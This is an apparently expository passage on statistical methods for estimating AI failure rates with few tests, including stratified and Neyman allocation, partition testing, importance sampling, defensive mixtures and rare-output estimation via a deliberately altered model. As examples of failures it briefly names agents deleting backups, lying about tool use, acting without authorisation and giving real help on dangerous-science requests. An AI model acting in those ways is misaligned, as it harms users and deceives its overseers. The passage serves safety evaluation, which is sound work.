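In the example, the severity-weighted plan assigns 79, 312, 526 and 83 tests to the four regions, which gives a standard error of 0.011 for an expected harm of 0.0459. Under proportional allocation, the standard error is 0.054, which is larger than the expected harm itself. Proportional allocation would need almost 23,000 tests to match the severity-weighted plan's standard error.

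Proportional allocation does so badly because, under it, each failure in region C or D adds 0.1 to the estimate. Three in four evaluations would have no such failure, and their estimates of expected harm would average 0.017. The other estimates would be more than twice the true value.

The table compares these plans with a few others. The standard errors all use the true failure rates.

| How the evaluator divides 1,000 tests | A | B | C | D | Standard error of prevalence (percentage points) | Standard error of expected harm |
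|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By exposure (proportional) | 900 | 80 | 19 | 1 | 0.166 | 0.054 |
| Equally | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.194 | 0.014 |
| Neyman, for prevalence | 680 | 268 | 45 | 7 | 0.132 | 0.031 |
| Neyman, with severity | 79 | 312 | 526 | 83 | 0.326 | 0.011 |
| By exposure × severity | 243 | 216 | 514 | 27 | 0.198 | 0.013 |
| By expected harm | 20 | 348 | 414 | 218 | 0.639 | 0.013 |
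| Halfway between the two Neyman plans | 380 | 290 | 285 | 45 | 0.161 | 0.014 |

No single allocation is best for estimating both prevalence and expected harm. The severity-weighted plan raises the standard error of the prevalence estimate to 0.33 percentage points, more than the prevalence itself, because it leaves region A with only 79 tests. A single failure in those tests would raise the estimate by 1.1 points, four times the true prevalence.

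Neyman faced the same problem with surveys that had several purposes. He thought unequal sampling could serve them all if the quantities of interest were closely correlated. If nobody knew at the time of sampling which quantities would matter, he recommended proportional allocation. An AI evaluator can usually name the quantities in advance, and so can compromise by averaging the number of tests that the two Neyman plans give each region. Every region then gets at least half the tests that either plan would give it, so neither variance can more than double and neither standard error can rise by more than 41%. In the example, both standard errors rise by about 21%.

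The best split of tests for estimating expected harm uses the square root of each region's failure rate. Splitting them in direct proportion to expected harm, a natural reading of "spend by risk", uses the full rate instead, so it puts too many tests in region D and almost none in region A.

Weighting each region by exposure times severity works about as well, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess any failure rates. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a review of research on software testing, reports a 1993 result by Tsoukalas and colleagues that this rule gives the lowest upper bound on expected harm when every test passes. If all 1,000 tests in the example passed, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.011, compared with 0.28 under proportional allocation. An evaluator who expects a clean record, or has no idea where the system fails, could reasonably start from this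 rule.

These figures assume that failures within a region are equally severe. If 1 in 100 failures in region C had a severity of about 9,000 and the rest had a severity of 10, as in the previous section, the average would still be 100, but the standard deviation of harm per test would rise from about 10 to 90. The severity-weighted rule would then put about 910 tests in region C, but those tests would have only a 9% chance of including an extreme failure. Splitting the region would help if the evaluator could tell beforehand which inputs might lead to extreme failures.

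Experiments also show the conflict between finding failures and measuring them. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested DistilBERT, a small language model that classified texts as positive or negative. With 200 tests, a stratified method guided by the model's uncertainty found 70 to 79 failures on average, depending on the dataset and the measure of uncertainty. Simple random sampling found 16 to 23 but estimated the model's accuracy better. The stratified method probably left too few tests for the many inputs on which the model was confident and usually right, much as the severity-weighted plan leaves too few for region A.

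### When some tests cost more

A test in region D may take hours of computing, and grading one in region C may take a biologist. If the budget is an amount of money and a test in region $i$ costs $c_i$, the best allocation for prevalence becomes

$$n_i \propto \frac{e_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}.$$

*The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual page for a SAS tool that draws survey samples, gives this formula. It also takes the square root of cost, so a region whose tests cost 100 times as much gets a tenth as many tests, relative to the others, as it otherwise would. For expected harm, the evaluator again multiplies by $s_i$.

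Suppose one test costs \$1 in region A, \$4 in B, \$25 in C and \$100 in D. The severity-weighted plan of 79, 312, 526 and 83 tests would cost \$22,777. For slightly less money, the evaluator could run 433, 852, 575 and 45 tests and cut the standard error of expected harm from 0.0114 to 0.0099. This second plan runs fewer of the expensive tests in region D and more tests elsewhere, mostly in A and B.

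### Approximate Neyman allocation for language models

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviations of a model that nobody has tested yet. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate to estimate them. They wanted to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark by grading only a few of the model's answers. They worked with four benchmarks of questions with known answers, covering school and university subjects, graduate science and the interpretation of images.

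The surrogate first answers every question ten times. The researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Questions whose ten answers all agree have zero entropy and form one region. The researchers sort the rest by entropy into four regions of equal size.

They then need a stand-in for each region's standard deviation. For each question, they take the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and they average this share over the region to get $q_i$. With $N_i$ questions in the region, the number of answers to grade is

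$$n_i \propto N_i\left(\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)} + 0.75\right).$$

The offset of 0.75 protects against a surrogate whose answers are consistent but predict the tested model's answers poorly. Without it, the region where all ten answers agree would get almost no tests, even though the tested model may still get some of those questions wrong. The offset also keeps the method fairly close to proportional allocation. It is large relative to the square root, which never exceeds 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain region is at most 1.67 times as likely to be tested as one in the most certain region. Offsets between 0.5 and 1 worked about equally well, while an offset of 5 made the allocation almost proportional and lost about half the method's advantage over proportional allocation.

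Liu and colleagues compared allocation rules on a benchmark of 3,000 questions, using the same five regions and budgets of 50 to 800 graded answers. They drew each sample 3,000 times and calculated the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true score. The baseline, uniform sampling, draws questions at random from the whole benchmark.

| Allocation rule | Mean squared error relative to uniform sampling |
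|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| By the square root of region size | 86.3% |
| Surrogate-based | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The surrogate-based rule came very close to the true Neyman allocation, which no evaluator could actually use. At a budget of 100, the surrogate-based rule appeared to do better (80.7% against 85.7%), which suggests that chance moves single results by several points. The square-root rule uses no information about uncertainty beyond the regions themselves, yet it achieved about two thirds of the improvement over proportional allocation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving tests out of the largest region.

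In the main experiments, the method reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer graded answers (22.9% on average). On the graduate science benchmark, for example, it needed 22 graded answers instead of 30. The savings don't account for the ten surrogate runs on each question, so they matter most when grading requires an expert.

Liu and colleagues also tried sampling individual questions according to the surrogate's uncertainty and correcting each result with its own importance weight. This did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, whether uncertainty was measured over words or over meanings. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the tested model, the question was unlikely to be selected. If it was selected, it got a very large weight and could dominate the estimate. In the stratified version, all questions in a region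 share one weight, and the offset keeps the weights of different regions close together.

The results come from questions with clear answers, and Liu and colleagues say open-ended outputs remain difficult because grading errors can hide the gain. Scattered answers mainly indicate that a question is hard, so they would probably be a poorer guide to region D, where a capable agent may do something unauthorised without hesitation.

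Evaluators can use the same approach to plan human checks of an automatic grader. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) considers essays scored by a language model, some of which people re-score to correct the model's errors. Its version of Neyman's rule assigns more human checks to groups where the grader's errors vary most, rather than to groups where the essays vary most. Stratifying also helps when the grader is too generous in one group and too strict in another. An evaluator with an automatic grader might need few human checks in region A but many in region C, where it is harder to tell real help from plausible nonsense.

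### Finding at least one failure

Everything so far concerns estimating a rate. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the system fails at all, the quantity to maximise is the chance of seeing at least one failure:

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}.$$

Software engineers have long debated whether dividing the inputs into regions ("partition testing") improves this chance over random testing. In simulations, the benefit was often small. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) found, counterintuitively, that partitioning was of little value.

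Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing does well when it gathers the failing inputs into a small region and tests that region enough. It can do much worse than random testing if the failures are spread through large regions that get few tests. It is never worse than random testing when all regions have the same size and get the same number of tests.

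Regions seldom have the same size. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the analysis, and the resulting theorem covers regions of any size. If each region gets tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The proof takes one line. Because the logarithm is a concave function,

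$$\sum_i e_i \ln(1-p_i) \le \ln\Big(1-\sum_i e_i p_i\Big).$$

After multiplying both sides by $n$, the left side is the logarithm of the chance that every test passes under proportional allocation, and the right side is the same logarithm for random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu report a later proof that no other allocation has this guarantee for every possible system.

The guarantee assumes that the regions don't overlap and that the tester draws inputs independently and with equal probability within each region. It also assumes that all failures count the same and that the tester knows nothing about where they are. These papers measure a region's size by its number of possible inputs. The algebra is the same if size is measured by exposure, as long as random testing means sampling from real use. Each region's share of the tests must also be a whole number, which it often isn't. With a budget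 of 500, for example, region D's share would be half a test.

In the example, the guaranteed gain is tiny. With 1,000 tests, random testing has a 93.9% chance of finding at least one failure, and proportional allocation has a 94.0% chance. Equal allocation is practically certain to find one, because it runs 250 tests in a region where 10% of tests fail.

But if the same prevalence of 0.279% came entirely from ordinary questions, equal allocation would run only 250 tests where failures can occur, and its chance of finding one would fall to 54%. The chance under proportional allocation would stay at 93.9%. Departing from proportional allocation therefore relies on knowing where the failures are. Chen, Tse and Yu don't object to it when the tester has good reasons, but otherwise they recommend proportional allocation.

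Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to partition testing because they treated the failure rates as fixed and known. Testers are normally uncertain about these rates, so Gutjahr modelled them as random and independent, with the same expected value in every region. Under these assumptions, averaged over the possible rates, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and with $k$ regions it can be up to $k$ times as likely.

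Partition testing helps most when regions differ greatly in size and most inputs within a region succeed or fail together. Suppose each of the four regions has a 1% chance of being completely broken and otherwise never fails. Four tests drawn from real use would mostly fall in region A, where tests after the first add nothing, and they would find a failure about 1.4% of the time. One test in each region would find a failure 3.9% of the time.

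The guarantee for proportional allocation covers the worst case, whereas Gutjahr's result is an average over the tester's beliefs. An evaluator who suspects that a missing safeguard could break a whole region has good reason to test every region at least a little, even one that accounts for only 0.1% of use. The assumption of independence is doubtful for language models, because one weakness in training could affect several regions at once. But Gutjahr also analysed a model with dependent failure rates, and partition testing was consistently better there too.

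## Testing likely failures more often and correcting for it

A stratified plan gives every input in a region the same chance of selection, even if the evaluator has good reason to think some are much more likely to cause a failure. With importance sampling, the evaluator can test those inputs more often and give each failure among them less weight.

### An example with a classifier

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 conversations typical of real use, and the new model would fail in 100 of them, a prevalence of 0.0010. If the evaluator tests the model on 1,000 of these conversations drawn at random, they will find one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is 0.0010, as large as the true prevalence.

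The evaluator runs a cheap classifier on all 100,000 conversations. It flags 5% of them, which contain 80 of the 100 failures. The evaluator then runs 500 tests on flagged conversations and 500 on the rest, and now finds about eight failures. Flagged conversations make up 5% of use but 50% of the tests, so each failure among them counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a failure. By the same calculation, each failure among the rest counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 failures. The estimated prevalence is the sum of these weights divided by 1,000. Its standard error is 0.00068, and random sampling would need about 2,180 tests to match that.

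Most evaluations of this kind produce an estimate that is slightly too low. The 500 unflagged tests contain 0.1 failures on average, so in about 90% of evaluations no failures turn up there, and the estimates from those evaluations average 0.0008. The rest usually have one, which raises the estimate by 0.0019, to about 0.0027. The average across all evaluations is correct only because these occasional high estimates offset the low ones.

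A poor classifier makes this much worse. If it flags only 20 of the 100 failures, the standard error rises to 0.00124, and the 1,000 tests are only as precise as about 650 random ones. Two thirds of evaluations then include no unflagged failure, and their estimates average 0.0002, a fifth of the true prevalence. The evaluator would probably not notice, because a standard error calculated from those results would also be far too small. In nearly two thirds of evaluations, the usual 95% confidence interval would exclude the true prevalence.

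By the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6% among unflagged conversations. Those failures alone would make the overall prevalence 0.57%. To claim a lower prevalence, the evaluator has to rely on evidence that the classifier works.

The table shows how the division between flagged and unflagged conversations affects the result.

| Flagged / unflagged tests | Failures found if the flags catch 80 | Standard error if the flags catch 80 | Standard error if the flags catch 20 |
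|---|---|---|---|
| Random (about 50 / 950) | 1.0 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| 313 / 687 | 5.2 | 0.00063 | 0.00107 |
| 500 / 500 | 8.1 | 0.00068 | 0.00124 |
| 900 / 100 | 14.4 | 0.00139 | 0.00276 |

The last plan finds the most failures but measures prevalence worse than random sampling does, even with the good classifier. It leaves only 100 tests for the 95% of conversations that the classifier did not flag.

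### Why the weights work

The target distribution $e(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ comes up in real use. The sampling distribution $q(x)$ is the probability that the evaluator draws it for a test. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. After $n$ tests on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimate of prevalence is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_k)\,w(x_k), \qquad w(x) = \frac{e(x)}{q(x)}.$$

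The factor $w(x)$ is the importance weight. To see that the estimate is right on average, consider a single test. The evaluator draws input $x$ with probability $q(x)$, so the expected value of the weighted result is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{e(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x e(x)\,f(x) = P,$$

which is the prevalence. The $q(x)$ cancels, so the result holds for a good classifier and a useless one alike. The only condition is that the evaluator has some chance of drawing every input that occurs in real use and causes a failure. If $f(x)$ is the severity of the failure instead of 1, the same formula estimates expected harm. (Evaluators can also apply this correction to a model's outputs on one fixed prompt, to study outputs too rare to meet by chance.)

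The choice of $q$ affects only the precision. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives an identity that makes the effect easy to see. It implies that when failures are rare,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) \approx \frac{P\,\bar w}{n},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the failures that occur in real use. Under random sampling every weight is 1. In the example, the good classifier gives $\bar w = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 1.9 = 0.46$, and the poor one gives 1.54. With 500 tests on each side, the classifier improves the estimate only if it flags more than half of the failures.

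### The best sampling distribution

If the evaluator drew only inputs that cause failures, in proportion to how often they occur in real use, then $q(x)$ would equal $e(x)f(x)/P$. Every weighted result would then equal $P$, so one test would be enough. Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* that nobody can use this distribution, because calculating the weights requires $P$, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. The evaluator would also have to know in advance which inputs cause failures. A good sampling distribution still comes close to this ideal, without making $q(x)$ very small anywhere.

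In practice the evaluator has at most a probability $h(x)$ that the system will fail on each input. The variance is then smallest when

$$q(x) \propto e(x)\sqrt{h(x)}.$$

This is the same square root as in Neyman's rule, and it again keeps the allocation moderate. A flagged conversation in the example is 76 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one, but the evaluator should be only about nine times as likely to test it. As the table shows, flagged conversations therefore get 313 tests and unflagged ones get 687, which is more than two thirds of the budget.

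### When the evaluator knows only relative exposures

The weights require exact probabilities, which the evaluator may not have. Usage records might show that one kind of request is three times as common as another without showing what share of all use either represents. Self-normalised importance sampling gets around this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\tilde P = \frac{\sum_k f(x_k)\,w(x_k)}{\sum_k w(x_k)}.$$

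If every weight is too large by the same unknown factor, the factor cancels. The estimate is slightly biased, but Owen notes that the bias usually becomes negligible as the sample grows. Passing inputs now matter too, because their weights are in the denominator. The evaluator must therefore have some chance of drawing every input that occurs in real use.

This version cannot reach zero variance even in theory. Its best sampling distribution draws failures half the time and successes half the time. With a prevalence of 0.0010 and 1,000 tests, that would give a standard error of about 0.00006, a sixteenth of the standard error from random sampling, so the theoretical limit is unlikely to matter to an evaluator.

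A more practical problem is that normalising can add noise. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, estimated the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. The experiment was run 2,000 times, each with 40 draws from a distribution centred on 2.326. The typical (root mean square) error was 0.26 percentage points with plain weights and 2.0 points with normalised ones, compared with 1.6 points for simple random sampling. Hesterberg therefore recommends plain weights for small probabilities, since the resulting estimate ignores the weights of the successes.

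But plain weights are very bad at estimating the opposite event. When Hesterberg used them to estimate the 99% chance of not exceeding 2.326, the typical error was about 200 percentage points. An evaluator using plain weights should estimate the failure rate directly rather than subtract an estimated pass rate from 100%. This problem doesn't arise in the classifier example, because fixing 500 tests on each side makes the weights add up to exactly 1,000.

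### Effective sample size

A few very large weights can dominate an estimate, so statisticians often report the effective sample size:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates. In Owen's example, a software project consists of ten tasks of random length, and the aim is to estimate the small chance that it takes more than 70 days. Making every task four times as long on average, to produce more delays, gave 10,000 simulated projects an effective sample size of about 4.9, with one project holding 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better.

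The effective sample size does not show how well the evaluator has estimated rare failures. In the classifier example, it is 552 whether the flags catch 80 failures or 20. The formula treats the test results as unrelated to the weights, but importance sampling is meant to give failures small weights. Owen's improved simulation reduced the variance by a factor of about 1,200, even though its effective sample size was only 7,470 from 200,000 runs.

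A high effective sample size can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1% of real use but only 0.01% of the evaluator's sampling distribution. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests include no such request. The weights in the sample could then all be close to 1, even though a request of this kind would have had a weight of 100. Hesterberg warns that an evaluator may be unable to detect this problem from the observed weights.

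### Capping the weights

Hesterberg's remedy is to draw part of the sample from the target distribution itself. If a share $\lambda$ of the tests comes from real use and the rest from some other distribution $g$, then

$$q(x) = \lambda e(x) + (1-\lambda)g(x),$$

and since $q(x)$ is at least $\lambda e(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. This is a defensive mixture. For rare failures, it also limits the variance to about $1/\lambda$ times that of random sampling, however badly the evaluator chose $g$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the standard error can be at most about 41% larger than under random sampling. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it can be about three times as large.

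Suppose the evaluator draws half of the 1,000 tests from all conversations and half from flagged ones. An unflagged failure then has the maximum weight of 2. The standard error is 0.00069 if the flags catch 80 failures, 0.00127 if they catch 20, and 0.00141 if they catch none.

Hesterberg generally uses values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when $g$ may match the failures poorly. In this example 0.1 would be too low, because drawing only a tenth of the tests from all conversations gives a standard error of 0.00143 even with the good classifier. A small $\lambda$ makes sense only if $g$ covers nearly all the failures.

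In Hesterberg's normal-variable experiment, drawing 10% of the sample from the target distribution as a safeguard raised the error with plain weights only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27 percentage points. With normalised weights, it cut the error from 2.0 points to 0.5.

Drawing exactly $\lambda n$ tests from real use is better than letting chance decide the number. Each input's weight has to reflect its overall probability of selection, regardless of which half of the sample it came from. For example, a flagged conversation among the 500 drawn from all use gets a weight of 0.095, like every other flagged conversation, not 1.

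#### Several kinds of failure

One sampling distribution may not suit every kind of failure. Hesterberg's main case was an electricity company deciding how much oil to stock for the winter. A shortage had about a 0.3% chance of happening and could result from a bad December, a bad January or several poor months together. With 500 simulated winters, a mixture of ordinary winters and one type of bad winter estimated the average cost of shortages about 26 times as efficiently as simple random sampling. Using a separate distribution for each of the seven combinations of months made the estimate more than 200 times as efficient as simple random sampling.

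An AI evaluator could similarly use one classifier for lies about tool use, another for deleted files and so on. Even if some of the classifiers are useless, a defensive mixture guarantees that the result won't be much worse than random sampling, but it could still be much worse than using the best classifier alone.

Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, limit this loss too by adding control variates, which are quantities with known true averages that the evaluator can use to correct for an unlucky sample. If the sample contains too many of the inputs that one classifier favours, the evaluator uses a regression to estimate how much this has distorted the result and adjusts for it. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, restate Owen and Zhou's finding and prove it.

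Suppose the evaluator draws a share $\alpha_j$ of the tests using classifier $j$, and $\sigma_j^2/n$ is the variance that this classifier alone would give with all $n$ tests. With the best adjustment, the variance of the combined estimate is at most

$$\min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n\alpha_j}.$$

The evaluator does at least as well as if they had used only the best classifier's share of the tests, without having to know which classifier is best. With four classifiers and equal shares, the standard error is at most twice what the best classifier would have achieved with the whole budget. He and Owen also show that keeping five classifiers in use, by requiring at least ten of 1,000 tests from each, raises the variance by at most about 4% compared with the best possible shares.

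### Combining weights with regions

An evaluator can fix the number of tests in each region, as in stratified sampling, and use importance weights within the regions. For example, coding agents that can delete backups make up 5% of region B but cause about half of its failures. Of the region's 268 tests under the Neyman plan, random selection would assign about 13 to these agents. Compared with random selection, assigning them about 47 tests would reduce the variance of region B's estimated failure rate by roughly 31%, but assigning them 134, half of the region's tests, would reduce it by only about 2%.

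*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) examines when this combination beats each method alone. Its version uses proportional allocation because the regions' variances aren't known in advance. It beats ordinary stratified sampling with the same allocation whenever the weights reduce the average variance within regions, with each region counted in proportion to its exposure. The weights can therefore increase the variance in some regions, as long as reductions in others outweigh the increase.

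The comparison with importance sampling is less simple. Combining the methods removes the chance variation in how many tests each region gets. But it also forces those numbers back to proportional allocation, when importance sampling might have sent many more tests to the regions with the most failures. The formula that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give for this trade-off overlooks that the two methods use different weights when a region's share of tests differs from its exposure. With that corrected, the combination wins if

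$$\sum_i \frac{e_i^2 p_i^2}{r_i} - P^2 \;>\; \sum_i e_i\left(1-\frac{e_i}{r_i}\right)V_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the share of tests that importance sampling would give region $i$, and $V_i$ is the variance of one weighted result within the region. The left side is the chance variation that the combination removes. It depends on the squares of the failure rates, so it tends to be small when failures are rare. The right side is the benefit of the extra tests that importance sampling sends to some regions.

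In the classifier example, treating flagged and unflagged conversations as two regions with proportional allocation would mean 50 flagged tests and 950 unflagged ones. The standard error would return to 0.00099, erasing almost all of the classifier's benefit. The evaluator can avoid this by giving each region $n r_i$ tests instead of $n e_i$. The right side then drops out, and the combination is never less precise than importance sampling alone.

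Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested their version on six datasets, using small models that classify images or records. They knew every correct answer, so they could simulate an evaluator who checks only some of the model's outputs, and repeat this 250 to 1,000 times. The table shows the main results as relative efficiency. A value of 2 means half the mean squared error of random sampling, so one check is about as informative as two random ones.

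| Dataset (share of outputs that are wrong) | Checks | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial records (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial records | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits, a smaller set (3.78%) | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
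| Digits | 80 | 1.20 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10, small photographs (18.83%) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default records (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets where errors were rarest. On MNIST, the researchers also tried favoring uncertain outputs more strongly, by sampling in proportion to the square root of the model's uncertainty instead of its fourth root. This raised the combined method's efficiency at 100 checks from 8.97 to 14.36. The result fits the square-root rule, assuming the model's uncertainty is a fair guide to its chance of being wrong.

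On the breast cancer records, importance sampling did worse than random sampling at seven of the eight sample sizes. The researchers sampled by the classifier's score, which seems to have been a poor predictor of its mistakes. Adding strata brought the efficiency to between 1.5 and 1.7 at every size.

The combination did worse than importance sampling in three of the table's rows. The differences on CIFAR10 and the industrial records were well within the simulation error. The difference on Digits looks larger, but the two methods had equal mean squared errors in a similar set-up in the paper's appendix.

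The table makes the credit default result look better than it should because it uses 500 checks, the sample size at which the combination did best out of the eight that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried. The combination was less efficient than random sampling at 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,000 checks, and its average efficiency over all eight sizes was 1.09. When a model is wrong nearly a fifth of the time, random sampling already finds plenty of errors, so the combination has less room to improve on it.

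All six models were conventional classifiers whose scores could be compared with known answers. The evidence for language models is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that weighting individual questions by a surrogate model's uncertainty did no better than uniform sampling.

### Measuring banned content on Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). User reports are a poor substitute because many people don't report the rule-breaking content they see, and some were looking for it.

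Each item has a number of views $C$ that day and a risk score $s$ from the company's existing safety models. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

$$C\,(s + \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. A language model then judges each sampled item against the written policy. The estimate is self-normalised, with weights that undo the effect of the risk score. The score therefore affects which items the language model sees but doesn't count as evidence that an item breaks the rules. New items without a score get the day's median, so that they still have a reasonable chance of selection.

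The constant $\varepsilon$ makes this a defensive mixture, because it adds a part proportional to views alone to the part proportional to views times risk. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives more protection by lowering the cap on the weights. Dobi and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ in a simulation where the average score was about 0.2, so the weights could still reach about 200,000. Capping them at 10 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.02.

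In three policy areas, using risk scores made the share of sampled items that broke the rules 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as sampling by views alone. These factors overstate the gain in precision. In the invented example, the classifier finds about eight times as many failures as random sampling, but improves precision only as much as running 2.2 times as many random tests would. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how many labels the scores saved. The company says it can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

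If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimates should become less precise but not biased. Whenever they replace the scoring model, Dobi and colleagues check this by comparing estimates based on the old and new scores. They also track the effective sample size and the width of the confidence intervals. But the weights can't correct wrong labels. In many policy areas, wrong labels and shifts in topic cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

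Wrong labels matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views break the rules, and the language model catches 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured prevalence, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. This recovers the true 0.1%, but only if the false-positive rate is accurate. If the evaluator mistakenly believed that rate was 0.05%, the corrected figure would be about 0.16%. Pinterest prefers to monitor these error rates and leave its main estimate uncorrected.

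An AI evaluator with an automatic grader has the same problem. In the classifier example, a grader that wrongly fails one passing output in 1,000 would produce about 0.5 false failures in the 500 unflagged tests, compared with 0.1 real ones. Each false failure would add 0.0019 to the estimate. Since there are so few unflagged failures, a person could quickly check every one before it goes into the estimate.

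## Estimating failures too rare to meet by chance

Suppose further safety training cuts the failure rate in region C, the dangerous-science requests, from 1% to one in a million. If the model receives a billion inputs a day, 19 million fall in region C, and the model gives real help on about 19 of them. Even if the evaluator spent all 1,000 tests on region C, they would almost certainly see no failures. They would need three million tests without a failure to support an upper bound of one in a million, and 100 million tests to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Replaying past conversations isn't enough to measure a rate this low either.

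Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rates of such rare failures with far fewer tests. These methods have to get the missing information from a version of the model that fails more often, from near misses, or from an assumption about how the worst inputs behave.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One request in a million may make the model fail every time, while all the others are safe, or every request may carry the same one-in-a-million chance of failure, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Jones and colleagues call the probability $p(x)$ that the model fails on input $x$ the elicitation probability. The region's failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over its inputs, so it is the same in both cases. But the evaluator has to find the unusual request in the first case, and an unusual answer to an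 ordinary request in the second. Choosing inputs with a classifier, as in the previous section, helps only in the first case.

Many harmful requests seem to have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

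Another language model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 samples per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests the judge made mistakes less often than that, because an error rate much above one in 50,000 would have flagged a larger share of requests.

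Small probabilities also add up across requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous.

### Sampling from a more failure-prone version of the model

To measure a small $p(x)$, Angell and colleagues use a version of the model that they have altered to give harmful answers more often. For each request, they:

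1. sample several hundred answers from the altered model;
2. have the judge decide which of them are harmful;
3. divide the probability that the original model would write each harmful answer by the probability that the altered model would write it, which gives the answer's importance weight;
4. add up these weights and divide by the number of answers sampled.

This is also importance sampling, but applied to answers instead of inputs. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model does so half the time. If every harmful answer has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, the evaluator sees about 250 harmful answers. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take about five million answers to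 be as precise.

Real weights are far from equal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the product over 200 tokens is about 17,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the altered model with the original at each token, much like a defensive mixture. They can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that all later ratios equal 1.

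With these precautions, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, compared with 10,000 times fewer in the idealised case. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which give an imprecise measurement at that level. That many samples would contain one harmful answer on average, and finding one is consistent with any true probability between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so they could not check estimates much below one in 10,000.

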